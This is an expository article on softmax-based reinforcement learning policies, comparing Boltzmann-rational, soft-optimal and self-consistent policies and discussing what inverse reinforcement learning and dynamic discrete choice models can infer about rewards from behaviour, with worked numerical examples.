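# Soft-optimal and directly parameterised policies: what each assumes about reward, learning and error

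## Policies, action-values and the softmax function

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of decisions. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Economists and psychologists describe people in much the same way when they treat choice as partly random.

There are two common ways to write down a policy. The first uses rewards to work out what each action is worth, then makes the better actions more probable. The second sets the probabilities directly through parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, which need not measure what any action is worth. The two can look identical on paper because both usually end with the same formula, the softmax function, but they assume different things about the agent. The difference matters most when the agent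 makes mistakes, is still learning, or is actually a group of different agents.

### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future. The reward function r(s,a) gives a numerical reward for each action in each state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and usually below 1.

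For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models the roads around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, the moves between segments at intersections. The rewards are negative and represent the time, fuel, stress and so on that driving involves. The destination is a state in which these negative rewards stop.

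Write π(a|s) for the probability that policy π gives to action a in state s. The value of a state, and the action-value or Q-value of an action, are then expected totals of future reward, in the notation of Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*:

V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) | s₀ = s, π ]

Q^π(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π ]

The superscript matters because an action's value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. For example, joining a motorway is a good move only if the driver will then take the right exit. The action-values under the best possible policy are called optimal and written Q*. A classical theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus guarantees that at least one policy is best from every starting state, so Q* is well defined.

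### The softmax function and temperature

The softmax function turns a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ into probabilities proportional to their exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

A Boltzmann policy applies this function to action-values divided by a temperature τ:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

If two actions have values 1 and 0 and the temperature τ is 1, the better action has probability e/(e + 1) = 2.718/3.718, or 0.73, and the worse one has 0.27. The better action's probability rises to 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5 and exceeds 0.9999 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the split is 0.52 to 0.48. Many writers use the inverse temperature β = 1/τ, so a high β means the agent almost always takes the best action.

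The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between action-values. Adding 1,000 to every value leaves them unchanged, because the extra factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. Doubling every reward makes behaviour less random, exactly as halving the temperature τ would. Choices alone therefore cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the temperature, so modellers often set τ to 1 and absorb its effect into the scale of the rewards.

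Two further quantities recur. Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when one action is certain and log n when n actions are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) )

The KL divergence between two distributions is 0 only when they are the same, and it is not symmetric. The divergence of the 73/27 split from a fair coin is 0.11, while the coin's divergence from the split is 0.12. The split has entropy 0.58, compared with 0.69 for the coin.

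Entropy also gives a reason to use the Boltzmann form. Suppose an agent maximises expected reward plus τ times the entropy of its policy. In the example above, with τ = 1, always taking the better action scores 1 + 0 = 1, and a fair coin scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19. The Boltzmann policy's 73/27 split scores 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31, the highest of any split. The policy that maximises this sum is called soft-optimal. Over many steps, the sum also includes the entropy of later choices, so a soft-optimal policy is the Boltzmann policy of modified "soft" action-values, which satisfy a recursion called the soft Bellman equation. Levine (2018) points out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that the problem becomes ordinary reward maximisation as the rewards grow without limit, because the entropy term becomes negligible by comparison.

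### What the numbers stand for

A directly parameterised policy commonly has the same outer form:

π(a|s) = exp(h(s,a,θ)) / Σ_b exp(h(s,b,θ))

Here θ is a vector of parameters and h(s,a,θ) is an action preference, which machine-learning researchers also call a logit. The preferences can be entries in a table (one for each state and action), weighted sums of features, or outputs of a deep neural network. Sutton and Barto stress that a preference has "no interpretation in terms of reward". A larger preference means only that the agent takes the action more often.

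Preferences of 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, just as values of 1 and 0 did. Suppose the two actions actually have rewards of 0 and 5, so that the agent usually takes the much worse one. This is a bad policy, but it is consistent as a directly parameterised one, because the preferences only describe what the agent does. A Boltzmann policy at temperature 1 would take the worse action less than once in a hundred choices under those rewards. Keeping the Boltzmann description would mean concluding that the agent's rewards, or at least its estimates of them, differ from the ones originally assumed.

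The tie to value also determines how the probabilities respond to a change in reward. If the reward for the second action rises by 1 in the earlier example, where the values were 1 and 0, the Boltzmann policy moves to 50/50 as soon as the values reflect the change. Preferences stay the same until learning changes them. Learning can also push preferences apart without limit, since they have no true values to converge to. Sutton and Barto observe that estimates of action-values converge to the true values, which differ by a finite amount, so a softmax over them at a fixed temperature never becomes deterministic.

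An outside observer may still be unable to tell the two kinds of agent apart. Someone who sees only the 73/27 split, and who may suppose any rewards at all, can treat the preferences as values. The strength of the Boltzmann description as a claim depends on the reward class, the set of reward functions that the modeller allows as explanations.

Agarwal and colleagues use "direct parameterization" only when each parameter is itself a probability, so that π(a|s) = θ(s,a) and the numbers for each state are non-negative and sum to 1. They contrast it with the softmax parameterisation, whose parameters may be any real numbers, and with restricted families such as neural networks, whose policy class (the set of policies that the parameters can express) may not include every policy. From here on, "directly parameterised" covers all of these, because none of them derives its probabilities from values.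 Sutton and Barto use "Boltzmann" for the softmax of preferences, but "Boltzmann policy" below always means a softmax of action-values.

### Policies to train and policies as models

People put policies to two quite different uses. An engineer who trains a robot arm to pick up objects has a reward, perhaps +1 for each object placed and a small penalty for jerky motion, and lacks a policy. Levine writes the standard task as a search for the parameters that maximise total expected reward:

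θ* = argmax_θ Σₜ E[ r(sₜ,aₜ) ]

Such a policy is random so that the agent can find better actions, which it could not do if it never varied them. The engineer chooses the temperature, if there is one, and treats mistakes as defects that training should remove.

A researcher who wants to predict taxi drivers has the opposite problem, because the drivers' behaviour is on record but their rewards are hidden. The policy is now a model of the drivers, and the test is how well it fits what they do, including their mistakes. A policy that drives better than they do is therefore a worse model of them. The choice of temperature is now an empirical claim about how erratic the drivers are. The same formula can serve both uses, but a justification for one does not necessarily apply to the other. For example, the fact that the entropy term helps a robot to explore is not evidence that human errors follow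 a softmax.

Two methods dominate the modelling side. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour and then predicts that the agent will go on pursuing that reward. Some assumption has to link reward to action, and the Boltzmann form is a frequent choice. Behaviour cloning skips the reward. It treats each observed state as an input and the action taken there as the correct answer, and fits a directly parameterised policy by ordinary supervised learning, typically by maximising the log-probability of the observed actions:

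θ̂ = argmax_θ Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

Behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning can produce the same number for a single repeated decision, though it means something different in each. If a person takes the first of two actions 73 times in 100, behaviour cloning gives a gap of log(73/27), about 1, between the preferences for the two actions. Inverse reinforcement learning with a Boltzmann model at temperature 1 also gives a gap of about 1, but between the actions' values.

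Ziebart and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning on a large scale in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and split them into about 13,000 trips. They assumed that the reward of a route is a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and chose the weights that made the recorded routes most probable. They then tested the model on 7,403 held-out trips. Given only the start and the destination, the model's most likely route shared on average 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 per cent when predicting the fastest route.

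That result depends on restricting the rewards. Without restrictions the problem has no unique answer. Ziebart and colleagues give the degenerate case in which every reward is zero, so every route is optimal and the reward is consistent with any behaviour. They argue against plain supervised learning on the grounds that purposeful behaviour unfolds over long sequences, where an algorithm often has to reason about distant consequences, and that this is difficult to do with general-purpose statistical methods. In a later paper, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues extend the approach to human behaviour in general, and reduce modelling it to recovering a utility function that depends on context.

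### Where the formulas came from

The softmax rule is older than reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto credit it to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959, and credit the name "soft-max" to John Bridle in 1990. Luce started from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive weight and that people choose it with probability proportional to its weight. Writing each weight as an exponential gives the softmax function.

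Luce's axiom concerns observable choice frequencies and makes no assumptions about the mental process behind them. L. L. Thurstone's older theory, from 1927, models that process by giving each option a fixed scale value, which random noise disturbs, and assuming that the person picks whichever option comes out highest. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley showed that the two theories agree if the noise is independent across options and follows the double exponential distribution, P(X ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)) in its standard form. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proves that no other noise distribution produces this agreement for choices among three or more options, although some others do for choices between pairs.

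He also found that a milder assumption leads to the same conclusion. Suppose someone is offered k identical cups each of coffee, tea and milk. If the probability that they choose coffee is the same for every k, then within Thurstone's theory the noise must be double exponential, and Luce's axiom follows. Temperature then naturally corresponds to the spread of the noise. On this account, a Boltzmann agent evaluates its options correctly except for a fresh, independent disturbance at each choice, which is a rather specific theory of error.

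Directly parameterised policies have a separate origin. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) considers any learner that draws its outputs at random from a distribution with adjustable parameters. It gives a family of learning rules, REINFORCE, whose average step raises expected reward. These rules were the starting point for what are now called policy-gradient methods. One of the paper's main examples is a unit with two possible outputs that passes a weighted sum of its inputs through the logistic function, which is the softmax function for two actions. The weighted sum is a preference, and the unit does not need to estimate the value of either output.

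The soft-optimal policy owes much to Brian Ziebart's work between 2008 and 2010. The 2008 model of the taxi drivers applies the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957. The principle is to choose, from all the distributions that match the evidence, the one that assumes nothing further. The evidence here was the average features of the drivers' routes, and in the resulting distribution a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward. When actions have uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues had only an approximation, which assumed that the uncertainty has limited effect on behaviour. Ziebart's 2010 work on maximum causal entropy dealt with that case properly. Levine cites it for "maximum entropy reinforcement learning", the name under which the same objective is now common in training.

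## Softmax over optimal values and softmax over soft values

A Boltzmann policy turns action-values into probabilities, but the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. Researchers make three different assumptions about that later behaviour and call all three resulting policies "Boltzmann". The policies are identical when there is only one decision to make, but over several decisions they can differ even in which action the agent takes most often.

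The simplest version uses the optimal action-values Q*:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q*(s,a)/τ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the sum over all actions gives the probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this policy Boltzmann-rational. Their parameter β, which they call a temperature, is the inverse temperature in the terms used here. The policy describes an agent that chooses at random now but evaluates each action as though all its later choices will be perfect. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) assumed this policy in a method for inferring rewards, and *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) uses it to model the expert from which a robot learns to navigate.

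The soft-optimal policy uses soft action-values, which count the entropy of later choices as well as their rewards:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q_soft(s,a)/τ)

The softmax over soft values is the policy in Ziebart's work on maximum causal entropy and in maximum entropy reinforcement learning. Economists describe the same policy differently and use it as their standard model of sequential choice.

The remaining version uses the values of the policy itself:

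π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q^π(s,a)/τ)

We can call this policy "self-consistent" because π appears on both sides of the equation. Its values account for the reward the agent will lose by continuing to choose randomly, but they include no bonus for the randomness. The learning algorithm SARSA targets this policy when the agent picks its actions by a softmax over its current estimates, because SARSA estimates the values of whatever policy the agent is following. In a related model from economics, Ke (2015) describes a decision maker who rationally anticipates her own future mistakes, and obtains a softmax model as a special case.

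### Deriving the soft-optimal policy

Take a single decision in which action a has reward r(a). The agent maximises

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) r(a) + τ H(π)

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, find the maximum without any calculus. Write Z = Σ_b exp(r(b)/τ), and let π_B(a) = exp(r(a)/τ)/Z be the Boltzmann policy. Its logarithm is r(a)/τ − log Z. The KL divergence of any policy π from π_B is therefore

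D(π‖π_B) = Σₐ π(a) log π(a) − Σₐ π(a) r(a)/τ + log Z

The first sum is minus the entropy of π. Multiplying through by τ and rearranging gives

J(π) = τ log Z − τ D(π‖π_B)

The term τ log Z does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π_B, so only the Boltzmann policy achieves the maximum score, τ log Z. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, that score is log(e + 1) = 1.31, as in the earlier example. The fair coin scored 1.19, and the shortfall of 0.12 equals its divergence from the Boltzmann split.

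Schulman and colleagues subtract a penalty for diverging from a reference policy, whereas the objective above adds entropy. If the reference policy is uniform over n actions, the two objectives differ by τ log n. This difference is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect a single decision, but it matters when an agent can choose between states that offer different numbers of actions.

For several decisions, work backwards. At the last one, the best achievable score is τ log Σ exp(r/τ), by the argument just given. At the decision before it, each action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted expectation of that score. Repeating the step gives the soft Bellman equation:

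Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q_soft(s,a)/τ)

The ordinary Bellman equation for Q* is the same except that V*(s) is the maximum of Q*(s,a) over actions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore calls the log-sum-exp a "soft" maximum. With n actions, the log-sum-exp lies between the largest action value and that value plus τ log n, and it reaches the upper limit when all actions are equally good. Skalse and Abate note that when γ is below 1, the soft equation has exactly one solution, so there is exactly one soft-optimal policy. There can be several ordinary optimal policies, because an agent may break ties between equally good actions however it likes.

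The soft Bellman equation applies the soft maximum only to the agent's actions. It takes an ordinary average over the next states, which the agent does not choose. One way to derive soft values is to suppose that the agent acted optimally and infer which actions it probably took. Levine shows that in a random environment, the naive form of this inference replaces the average of V_soft with log E[exp(V_soft)], which the best outcome dominates. A gamble with even chances of reaching states worth 10 and −10 should be worth 0, but at a temperature of 1 the naive formula gives 9.3, so an agent that used it would take large risks. Levine's corrected derivation keeps the environment's transition probabilities fixed during the inference, which restores the soft Bellman equation.

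### A bonus for having options

Suppose there is no discounting and the temperature is 1. Action A leads to a state with one action, worth 1. Action B leads to a state with four actions, each worth 0.9. Neither A nor B gives an immediate reward.

The ordinary optimal values are 1 for A and 0.9 for B, so the Boltzmann-rational policy picks B with probability 1/(1 + e^0.1), or about 0.48. The soft value of A is still 1. The soft value of B is

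log(4 × e^0.9) = 0.9 + log 4 = 2.29

and the soft-optimal policy picks B with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.29), or about 0.78. B has a lower reward than A whatever the agent does next, and the soft-optimal agent takes it nearly four times in five. The extra log 4 is the entropy of a uniform choice among the four actions.

The self-consistent policy agrees with the Boltzmann-rational one here because all four actions have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. The two policies differ if one of B's four actions is worth 0.9 and the other three are worth nothing. The self-consistent agent expects to pick one of the bad actions more than half the time, so it values B at only 0.41. The soft value of B also falls, but only to 1.70, still well above A.

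| Policy | Probability of B when B's four actions are worth 0.9 each | Probability of B when they are worth 0.9, 0, 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Soft-optimal | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Self-consistent | 0.48 | 0.36 |

In the original example, the two policies favour different actions only when the temperature τ exceeds about 0.07, because B's bonus of τ log 4 then outweighs the 0.1 difference in reward. A Boltzmann-rational agent prefers A at every temperature, since its most probable action is always optimal. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points to the same difference, noting that policies maximising causal entropy may take suboptimal actions with high probability.

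In some environments the two policies hardly differ. The 2021 navigation paper compares them on a grid with walls only around the outside, where each move has a cost of 1 until the agent reaches a goal. With four possible moves, the entropy bonus can be as large as log 4 = 1.39 per step, which exceeds the cost of the move. The soft costs are therefore negative everywhere, unlike the ordinary costs. But the differences between neighbouring moves are similar under both, and both policies head for the goal. The choice between them matters most when actions lead to states with very different numbers of good options.

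### A fully optimal agent with private shocks

Economists reached the soft-optimal formulas by assuming an agent who makes no mistakes. The best-known case is Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided whether to replace each bus's engine with a rebuilt one. Rust (1985), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes*, assumes that Zurcher minimised the expected discounted cost of running each bus. The statistician knows the mileage since the last replacement, but Zurcher also had unrecorded information. He may have had good reasons to replace one engine and keep another with the same mileage.

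In the model, the agent sees a private shock ε(a) for each action before choosing, and takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). Suppose the shocks are independent across actions and follow the double exponential distribution, centred on zero and with a spread proportional to τ. Two facts then give the soft-optimal policy. The first is the one that connected Luce with Thurstone: the probability that action a comes out highest is the softmax of Q(s,a)/τ. The other is that the expected value of the highest total is

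E[ maxₐ (Q(s,a) + ε(a)) ] = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

This is the state's value to the agent before it sees the shocks there, and it is the same expression as V_soft. Substituting it into the ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that maximises reward including the shocks gives the soft Bellman equation. The log 4 in the example is then the expected value of the largest of four independent shocks, each with mean zero.

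The derivation also needs an assumption Rust calls (A6). Given the current mileage and the decision, this month's shock must carry no information about next month's mileage or shock. A temporary shortage of mechanics might satisfy this, but a hidden crack in the engine would not, because it would still be there next month. Zurcher would have to consider the crack when looking ahead, and the simple formula would no longer describe his choices.

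Rust estimated such a model with the nested fixed point algorithm. Its inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for a trial set of costs, and its outer loop adjusts the costs to make the recorded decisions more probable. He published the Zurcher study in 1987 as *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) proved that this method and Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Both are slow because they must solve the soft Bellman equation again after every adjustment. In 1993, the economists Hotz and Miller introduced a shortcut that estimates the choice probabilities directly from the data and computes approximate soft values from them.

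*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) compares the two literatures' interpretations of the same equations. The agent maximises reward plus entropy in one and reward plus shocks in the other. Both give the same softmax policy, so records of states and actions cannot show which interpretation is correct.

### Whether the agent really values options

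The stories give the bonus different meanings. If the shocks are real, a person who picks B sees how the four options look on the day and takes the best one. The log 4 is then a benefit the person receives, and picking B is sensible. If the randomness comes from carelessness, having four options of equal value is worth no more than having one, and the model attributes to the person a taste they may not have.

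Even on the shock reading, extra options benefit the agent only if they differ in some way that matters to it. Four identical doors into the same room would share a single shock, so the agent would gain nothing from having all four. The formula still adds log 4, because it draws a separate shock for each listed action. If the modeller listed a hundred copies of the action worth 0.9, the predicted probability of B would rise to 0.99, so the prediction depends partly on how the modeller lists the actions.

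Skalse and Abate defend the entropy term as a model of limited rationality. A fallible traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing a connection would be costly. They suggest that the entropy term roughly captures this preference for plans that survive mistakes. It does when both routes offer the same number of actions. At a temperature of 1, a state with actions worth 1 and 0.9 has a soft value of 1.64, while a state with actions worth 1 and −10 has a soft value of barely more than 1. But adding an action never lowers a soft value, however bad the action is. If the direct route involves no decisions and the other route adds a chance to blunder at each connection, those chances do not count against the other route under the soft-optimal policy. They do under the self-consistent policy, which seems the better model of this traveller.

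Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, turn the question into one that data can answer. They add a parameter κ (kappa) that charges the agent for the number of options in a later state. With τ = 1, a state with n actions is worth

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)) − κ log n

When κ = 0, this is the usual soft value, and the agent always prefers more options. When κ = 1, an extra option that is as good as the existing ones doesn't change the state's value, and one that is worse than average makes the state less attractive. When κ is above 1, the agent would accept a lower reward to avoid choosing. In the example, the value of B is 0.9 + (1 − κ) log 4, and the probability of B falls from 0.78 at κ = 0 to 0.48 at κ = 1 and 0.18 at κ = 2.

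Fudenberg and Strzalecki give the example of a school leaver who can either start work and stay in one kind of job, or go to college and later choose between two. If all the outcomes are equally attractive and discounting is slight, the standard model with κ = 0 predicts that the student will choose college about two times in three, only because having a second job to choose from adds log 2 to the value of college. Fudenberg and Strzalecki say they would sometimes prefer one great option to the same option accompanied by several awful ones, because choosing takes effort and they make mistakes.

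Evidence about κ comes from choices between sets of options, because every value of κ gives the same softmax probabilities in a single decision. Suppose someone who picks each of two items half the time can choose between having both available tomorrow and having only one. A person with κ = 0 picks the pair more often than the single item, and a person with κ = 1 is indifferent. Similarly, leaving price aside, someone who would skip one magazine issue in five when buying singly should subscribe more than half the time only if κ exceeds 0.32.

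The value of κ also affects when an agent prefers to decide. When κ = 0, each choice brings a bonus, and an impatient agent wants bonuses early, so it prefers to decide today what it will receive next year. When κ is 1 or more, it postpones decisions. Fudenberg and Strzalecki regard any general tendency to postpone decisions as another reason to allow positive values of κ. Without such comparisons, an observer has little basis for assuming that an agent has the full taste for options, unless there is independent reason to think that its options differ and that their appeal varies from day to day.

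Setting κ = 1 has the same effect as Schulman and colleagues' penalty with a uniform reference policy. Their objective differs from the entropy bonus by τ log n, which is the bonus for the number of options.

### When a policy depends on its own mistakes

The self-consistent policy avoids the bonus and accounts for the agent's fallibility. Its weakness is that several such policies may exist for the same rewards and temperature.

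Each of the three recursions summarises the action-values in the next state as a single number. The Boltzmann-rational policy uses the maximum, the soft-optimal policy uses the log-sum-exp, and the self-consistent policy uses the average value under its own choices, Σₐ π(a|s)Q(s,a). A recursion has a unique solution if its summary is a non-expansion, which means that changing every action-value by at most d changes the summary by at most d. Discounting then shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions towards zero as the recursion is repeated.

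The maximum and the log-sum-exp are both non-expansions, but the self-consistent average is not. For example, with two actions worth 2 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the average is 1.76. Raising the better action's value by 1, to 3, raises the average by 1.10, to 2.86. The average rises by more than the value does because the agent also takes the better action more often.

Michael Littman had known since 1996 that this average lacks the property. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first published example in which it leads to two distinct solutions. The example has two states and two actions, with a discount factor of 0.98 and an inverse temperature of 16.55. When they ran SARSA on it, the value estimates never settled, because random variation in the updates kept moving them from one solution to the other.

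An even simpler problem shows how this can happen. An agent can stop, which gives no reward and ends the task, or continue, which gives a reward of 0.2 and returns it to the same choice. The discount factor is 0.98 and the temperature is 1. Two different expectations about the agent's future choices can each turn out to be correct. If the agent expects to continue almost every time, the rewards add up over a long run and continuing is worth nearly 10 more than stopping, so it does continue almost every time. If it expects to stop soon, continuing is worth only 0.52 more than stopping, so it continues just 63 per cent of the time and does stop soon.

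This complicates using the self-consistent policy to infer rewards. Inference requires the probability of the observed behaviour under a given reward, and here the model gives two. Having two solutions may still be realistic, since a person's confidence that they will persist with something can affect whether it is worth starting. But the modeller then needs a further assumption about which solution the agent has reached.

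Asadi and Littman's remedy is to use a different summary, which they call mellowmax:

mm_ω(x) = (1/ω) log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(ω xᵢ) )

Mellowmax is the log-sum-exp with the bonus for the number of options removed, so four actions worth 0.9 each have a mellowmax of 0.9. It approaches the maximum as ω grows and the plain average as ω approaches zero. It is a non-expansion for every ω, so the recursion has a unique solution. When ω = 1, it matches Fudenberg and Strzalecki's formula with κ = 1.

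The mellowmax summarises the action values but does not specify a policy. Asadi and Littman therefore choose the policy with the greatest entropy among those whose average value equals the mellowmax. This is a Boltzmann policy over the agent's own values, with a temperature that varies from state to state. Under this policy, the agent's expectations about itself are again correct, and they are unique.

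The drawback of mellowmax is that it implies a different pattern of mistakes from an ordinary softmax. If two actions are worth 10 and 0 and ω = 1, the mellowmax is 9.31, so the agent must take the worse action 7 per cent of the time for its average to equal that value. An ordinary softmax at temperature 1 would take it about once in 22,000 choices. As the gap between the two values grows, the probability of taking the worse action falls exponentially under the ordinary softmax, but only in inverse proportion to the gap under mellowmax. Asadi and Littman designed the operator for learning and planning, and its convergence there is not evidence that people or animals make mistakes in this pattern.

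Later work on training has qualified the case for mellowmax. Gan, Zhang and Tan (2020), in *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator*, argue that it can smooth too much because it ignores the probability of each action when it combines their values, and they propose a modified version. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) returns to the ordinary softmax average. Using this average instead of the maximum in deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate action-values, raised their test scores, even though the theory doesn't guarantee a unique solution. An engineer can accept the lack of a guarantee if the trained system performs well, but someone inferring rewards from behaviour still needs to know which policy the model predicts.

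### Reward and temperature

Over many decisions, as over one, all three policies depend on the reward only through its ratio to the temperature. For the soft-optimal policy, divide the soft Bellman equation by τ:

Q_soft(s,a)/τ = r(s,a)/τ + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s′,b)/τ)

The reward and the temperature now appear only in the ratios r/τ and Q_soft/τ. Multiplying both the reward and τ by 10 makes Q_soft 10 times larger and leaves every probability unchanged. The probabilities under the Boltzmann-rational and self-consistent policies are also unchanged, because Q* and Q^π are expected total rewards and so scale with the reward.

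Recording longer sequences of behaviour therefore does not separate β from the scale of the reward, but outside information can fix that scale. If an analyst knows what a rebuilt engine costs and assumes that Zurcher was minimising costs in dollars, the analyst can also estimate the spread of his private shocks in dollars. Without such information, a higher fitted β could mean either that one person is more rational than another or that they have more at stake. Other changes to a reward besides rescaling also leave the policy unchanged.

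With a fixed temperature, choices also become more random as rewards get further away. Suppose an agent chooses now between rewards of 5 and 0, with τ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the reward arrives at once, it chooses the larger one 99 per cent of the time. If both rewards arrive 20 steps later, with no decisions in between, discounting shrinks the difference to 0.61 and the agent chooses the larger one only 65 per cent of the time. Fudenberg and Strzalecki show that such choices approach complete randomness as the delay grows. An observer who saw only the distant choices and left discounting out of the model would greatly overestimate the agent's noise or greatly underestimate how much it cares about the rewards.

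## How much soft-optimality assumes about behaviour

Rescaling the reward and the temperature together leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged. So many other changes do the same that an observer who can choose any reward can make almost any behaviour soft-optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) identifies exactly which rewards make a given policy soft-optimal.

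### A reward for any policy

Let π be a policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state, and let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. Then π is the soft-optimal policy at temperature τ for the reward

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

and v(s) is the soft value of each state.

To prove this, try v as a solution of the soft Bellman equation. The last term of the reward cancels the discounted value of the next state:

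Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s)

The log-sum-exp of these action-values is

V_soft(s) = τ log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/τ) = v(s) + τ log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s)

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the equation, and the equation has only one solution when γ is below 1. The soft-optimal policy gives each action the probability exp((Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))/τ), which is π(a|s).

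Every reward for which π is soft-optimal fits the formula above. If π is soft-optimal for some reward r, taking logarithms of the policy gives τ log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s). Expanding Q_soft and rearranging gives that formula with v = V_soft.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward τ log π(a|s). This reward only restates the policy on a different scale, with higher rewards for actions the agent takes more often. Every state has value zero, so the agent has no reason to look ahead.

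Other choices of v explain the same behaviour quite differently. Suppose a pupil chooses once between studying for an exam and watching television, and studies with probability 0.73, where the temperature is 1 and γ is 0.9. One compatible reward gives 1 for studying, 0 for television and nothing afterwards, so the pupil enjoys studying. Another gives −8 for studying, 0 for television and 10 at the next step for having passed. The pass is worth 9 after discounting, so studying is again worth 1 more than television, but this pupil hates studying. Cao and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the action-value, which adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows. The policy determines only the differences between these totals.

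With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but a policy has only n(k − 1) free probabilities, because those in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, which are the values v(s). Any two rewards compatible with the same policy therefore differ by a term u(s) − γ E[u(s′)] for some function u of the state. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding such a term, known as shaping, never changes an ordinary optimal policy either.

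A modeller who wants a single reward has to choose one by convention. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) estimate the policy from the data and then use a least-squares criterion to pick one compatible reward. They say clearly that this selects a representative reward without removing the ambiguity. The agent's behaviour gives no evidence for that reward over the other compatible ones.

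### The behaviour that soft-optimality excludes

With no restriction on the reward, soft-optimality excludes only two kinds of behaviour. One is never taking an available action. An exponential is always positive, so no finite reward can make an action's probability zero. This rules out little in practice, because someone who takes an action with probability one in a million will probably also never take it in a record of a thousand choices.

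The other is dependence on history. A soft-optimal policy depends only on the current state, so it cannot describe someone who avoids eating the same lunch two days running. But the modeller can add yesterday's lunch to the state, and the theorem then applies to the larger problem. In the extreme, the state can contain the full history.

The theorem concerns a known policy in a single environment. Ordinary optimality determines the reward even less in that setting, because the observer learns only which action is best, not by how much. Under soft-optimality with a known temperature, the probabilities of two actions give the exact difference between their action-values. So soft-optimality constrains the rewards that an observer can attribute to an agent, though it barely constrains the agent's behaviour.

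### What a restricted reward rules out

Suppose a diner chooses among dishes priced at 5, 8 and 12, and orders them with frequencies 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. A modeller assumes that the diner cares only about spending less, so the reward is −θ × price with θ at least 0. We can set τ to 1 because θ absorbs it. The probability of each dish is then proportional to exp(−θ × price), which never rises with price. For any θ, the model therefore predicts that the diner orders the dish at 5 at least as often as the dish at 8, but the diner actually orders the dish at 8 more than three times as often.

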